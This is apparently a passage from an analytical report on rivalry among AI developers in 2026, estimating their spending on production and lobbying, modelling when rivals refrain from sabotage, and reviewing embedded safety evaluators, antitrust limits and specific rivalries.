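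OpenAI and Anthropic now both spend much more. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs were about $20.9 billion. The same calculation gives $17.5 billion for Anthropic. Its research and development alone cost $9.74 billion in the first half of the year, according to R&D World. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases, but only $70 billion of that is due within twelve months (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*), so the commitments don't belong in a table of spending.

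The best figures on disruption spending cover lobbying and elections. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $5.75 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and another $3.64 million in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | Source | Reliability |
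|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production: capital spending of the four companies, January–September | $257.4bn | $496.7bn | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* | Good, but includes data centres for other cloud customers |
| Production: OpenAI's costs | $34bn (full year) | $20.9bn (third quarter) | Cape Fear Advisors; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* | Fair: leaked accounts and press reports |
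| Production: Anthropic's costs | $9.7bn (full year) | $17.5bn (third quarter) | Epoch AI; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* | Fair for 2025, good for 2026 |
| Defence: security | No figure | No figure | None | None |
| Disruption, at most: lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic | about $2.4m (first half) | $9.4m (January–September) | digi.no; Infobae | Good for the total, poor for the purpose |
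| Disruption, at most: AI super PACs | Counted under 2026 | $79m (whole election cycle) | Press counts | Fair for the total, poor for the purpose |

The biggest gap is the lack of a security figure. The cost breakdowns reported for OpenAI and Anthropic don't list security separately, so the production rows include some defence spending. If security were 2% of costs, which is only a guess, the two companies would have spent about $770 million on it in the third quarter, more than 200 times what they spent on lobbying.

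The figures in the disruption rows are upper limits because much of this money had other purposes. Anthropic, for example, also lobbied on children's online safety and on who should pay for data centres' electricity. Older technology companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

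### If a tenth of chips and hiring is denial

The middle of the four companies' forecast for 2026 is $730 billion. If half of that buys chips, and hiring and paying AI researchers adds $20 billion, the total is $385 billion. Both the half and the $20 billion are guesses. This comparison counts all the lobbying and campaign money as disruption, rounded up to $150 million to allow for advertisements and lawsuits. The table shows how the ratio changes if part of the $385 billion is denial.

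| Share counted as denial | Production | Disruption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750bn | $0.15bn | 5,000 to 1 |
| 1% | $746bn | $4bn | 187 to 1 |
| 10% | $711bn | $39bn | 18 to 1 |

At a tenth, denial would cost over 250 times as much as all the visible attacks together. The ratio is therefore of little use until someone can estimate how much denial there is. Production still accounts for most of the spending in every row, and no public evidence supports a figure as high as a tenth.

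Buying chips to leave them idle has also become harder to afford. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A company that spends more than it takes in has to borrow or use its savings to buy chips it doesn't need.

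### Cheap acts with large effects

Spending is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a $5 million hacking campaign delays Anthropic's next model by a month, and Anthropic loses a tenth of that month's sales. Based on its third-quarter revenue, the loss would be $565 million, over a hundred times what the attack cost. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic cost its rivals nothing, so it would not appear in the table even if one of them had quietly asked for it.

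Spending totals can also make a conflict look more harmful than it is. The two super PAC networks spent over $20 million on opposite sides of one New York primary, and much of the effect cancelled out. It is therefore better to estimate the effect of each hostile act separately and use the totals only to see where most of the effort goes.

### When patience keeps the peace

A developer that would profit from a single attack on a rival may refrain because the rival could retaliate for years. Suppose two developers decide every quarter whether to attack each other. Each earns R if neither attacks and P if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker earns T, which is more than R, and the victim earns less than P. If there were only one quarter, both would attack.

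Let w be the value today of a dollar earned next quarter. Suppose also that each developer holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks every quarter. Permanent restraint is worth

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w)

Attacking now brings T once and P in every later quarter, which is worth

T + wP / (1 − w)

Restraint is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), or

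w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If R is $10 billion, T is $14 billion and P is $6 billion, w must be at least 0.5. The attacker gains $4 billion once and then loses $4 billion every quarter. The next table shows what changes the result, with R still at $10 billion.

| Situation | T | P | Weight needed on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 14 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Each quarter of attacks brings an expected penalty of $2bn | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
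| Once conflict starts, each side loses $4bn a quarter in supplies or sales | 14 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A successful attack brings a large lead | 30 | 6 | 0.83 |

The second row describes law and the third describes shared suppliers. When rivals rent computers to each other or sell each other's models, both lose that business if they fight, so they need less patience to stay at peace. The protection is weaker if only one depends on the other.

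Traceability helps in two ways. It makes a penalty more likely, and it lets the victim respond sooner. If the victim needs k quarters to identify the attacker, the attacker earns T in all of them, and the condition becomes

wᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the starting example, a year's delay raises the weight needed from 0.5 to 0.84.

Retaliating forever is also dangerous if the victim might blame the wrong company. Two quarters of mutual attacks followed by a return to restraint are enough to deter an attack if w is at least 0.62.

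### Why an expected end weakens restraint

The weight w depends on a developer's patience and on the chance that there will be another quarter to retaliate. Suppose a developer values next quarter's money at 97% of today's. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each quarter, w is 0.87. If that chance is 25%, so that the race lasts about a year on average, w is 0.73. At 50%, w is 0.485, which is too low to sustain restraint even in the starting example.

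A known end date makes restraint even harder to sustain. Nobody can retaliate after the last quarter, so both sides attack in it. Because those attacks will come anyway, neither side has anything to lose by attacking in the quarter before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so both sides attack from the first.

AI developers have some reason to expect their competition to end. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

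That is a lot to conclude from one estimate. METR's range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But a developer that believed the extrapolation would have a w of around 0.73, which is enough for restraint when T is $14 billion but not when T is $30 billion. A developer that expects the race to end soon probably also expects winning to be worth more.

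### What rivals have delivered together

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts. In the same month, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said it would still allow safety tests, so rivals can evidently keep cooperating on safety during a dispute over something else.

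Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, security flaws and dangerous abilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much members share.

The newest promises concern embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who have no other significant business with the developers, control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.

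Anthropic has delivered more of its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers and office space, but still have no access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined passages from METR's findings but can't veto the findings, and METR may object publicly to a removal. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

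OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

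In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That was still the case at the end of November. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes might achieve little without enough access, money and influence on decisions.

Evaluators could shorten the delay k in the formula if they noticed that a rival had broken a promise to slow down. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures would help only if rivals published comparable ones.

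Secrecy limits these arrangements. Reuters reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic also removed much of METR's November report, partly because the removed material might have taught others how to go faster. None of these arrangements commits anyone to slow down, and Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

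### The antitrust obstacle

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court might well treat a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models as an agreement to limit output, whatever the reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

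Exchanging warnings about hackers is much safer. The two federal competition agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Sharing release dates or computing plans is riskier because competitors can use them to judge how hard they need to compete.

OpenAI has lobbied for information sharing to be protected from antitrust law, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Without that protection, a developer can still slow down on its own, and the government can impose a limit on everyone. Independent evaluators could check each company separately and publish only general conclusions, though this wouldn't make a private agreement to delay models lawful.

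### Estimates for three rivalries

Suppose, as a guess, that the chances of winning the market for business customers are 35% for Anthropic, 30% for OpenAI, 20% for Google, 5% for Musk's xAI, 5% for the Chinese developer Moonshot and 5% for everyone else combined. For a developer with chance pᵢ, the value of weakening a rival with chance pⱼ, relative to an equal improvement of its own, is then pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ).

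| Attacker and target | Value of attack relative to improvement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI on Anthropic | 0.50 |
| Anthropic on OpenAI | 0.46 |
| Moonshot on Anthropic | 0.37 |
| Anthropic on Moonshot | 0.08 |
| xAI on OpenAI | 0.32 |
| OpenAI on xAI | 0.07 |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

With Google close behind, an attack by either company has to cost about half as much as an improvement to be worthwhile. Too little is known about either company's security to estimate what an attack would cost. The penalty for an attack should be high, since both companies operate under American courts and depend on investors. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own share sale to 2027.

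When r is 1, making Anthropic 10% less effective would raise OpenAI's chance of winning by 1.05 percentage points. If OpenAI had a 30% chance of being caught and would then lose 5% of its valuation, the expected penalty would be $18.75 billion. The attack would then be worthwhile only if winning were worth about $1.8 trillion more than losing. OpenAI also couldn't easily exhaust Anthropic in a price war, because Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

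Both developers probably still expect to compete for long enough to make restraint worthwhile, since they are making plans and signing contracts for years ahead. The result is that they race, and attack each other only through low-effort attempts to damage reputations. This judgement would change if their internal plans treated one of the next few models as decisive, because winning would then be worth more and they would expect to compete for less time.

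### Anthropic and Moonshot

Moonshot has many competitors, so most of the benefit of damaging Anthropic would go to others. A 10% cut in Anthropic's effectiveness would raise Moonshot's chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points. If distillation made Moonshot's effort four times as effective, its chance would rise from 5% to 17%. Distillation is therefore far more attractive than sabotage, and Anthropic can't fully prevent it while selling its models' answers.

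Moonshot faces weak penalties. An American court would struggle to collect damages in China, and Anthropic can't threaten to cut off service because it already refuses to serve Moonshot. Expecting to compete for a long time does little to restrain a company when its victim has so few ways to retaliate.

If Anthropic's accusations are true, the outcome is racing, with theft by one side and defence by the other. Anthropic also lobbies on chip export controls, citing security. If a company forecast showed that this lobbying was worth the money only because it weakened Chinese competitors, the outcome would instead count as one-sided sabotage by Anthropic, though by legal means. Sabotage by the Chinese government would be a separate matter, because a state can have reasons to attack that Moonshot lacks.

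### OpenAI and Musk's companies

OpenAI has several rivals, so it has little reason to attack xAI, because weakening xAI would mostly help Anthropic and Google. xAI has more to gain from weakening OpenAI, although improving Grok would still be worth about three times as much. Each company has accused the other of taking knowledge, so neither seems to trust its own security. The penalty for a failed lawsuit hardly matters to either company. OpenAI asked for $1.04 million in costs after xAI's trade-secret case.

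At least commercially, SpaceX and OpenAI now have longer-term reasons to cooperate, and both have more to lose from a break than they did in the summer. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, Finance.ua reports, and will need tenants for its new data centres. It has also agreed to keep OpenAI's models in Grok Build.

The competition is best described as one-sided sabotage by legal means. This assumes that Musk brought his lawsuit against OpenAI at least partly to weaken it, which seems likely but isn't proven. Without that assumption, the competition would count as racing. It would count as mutual conflict if an OpenAI forecast from August showed that cutting off Cursor was worthwhile only because Cursor would lose customers.
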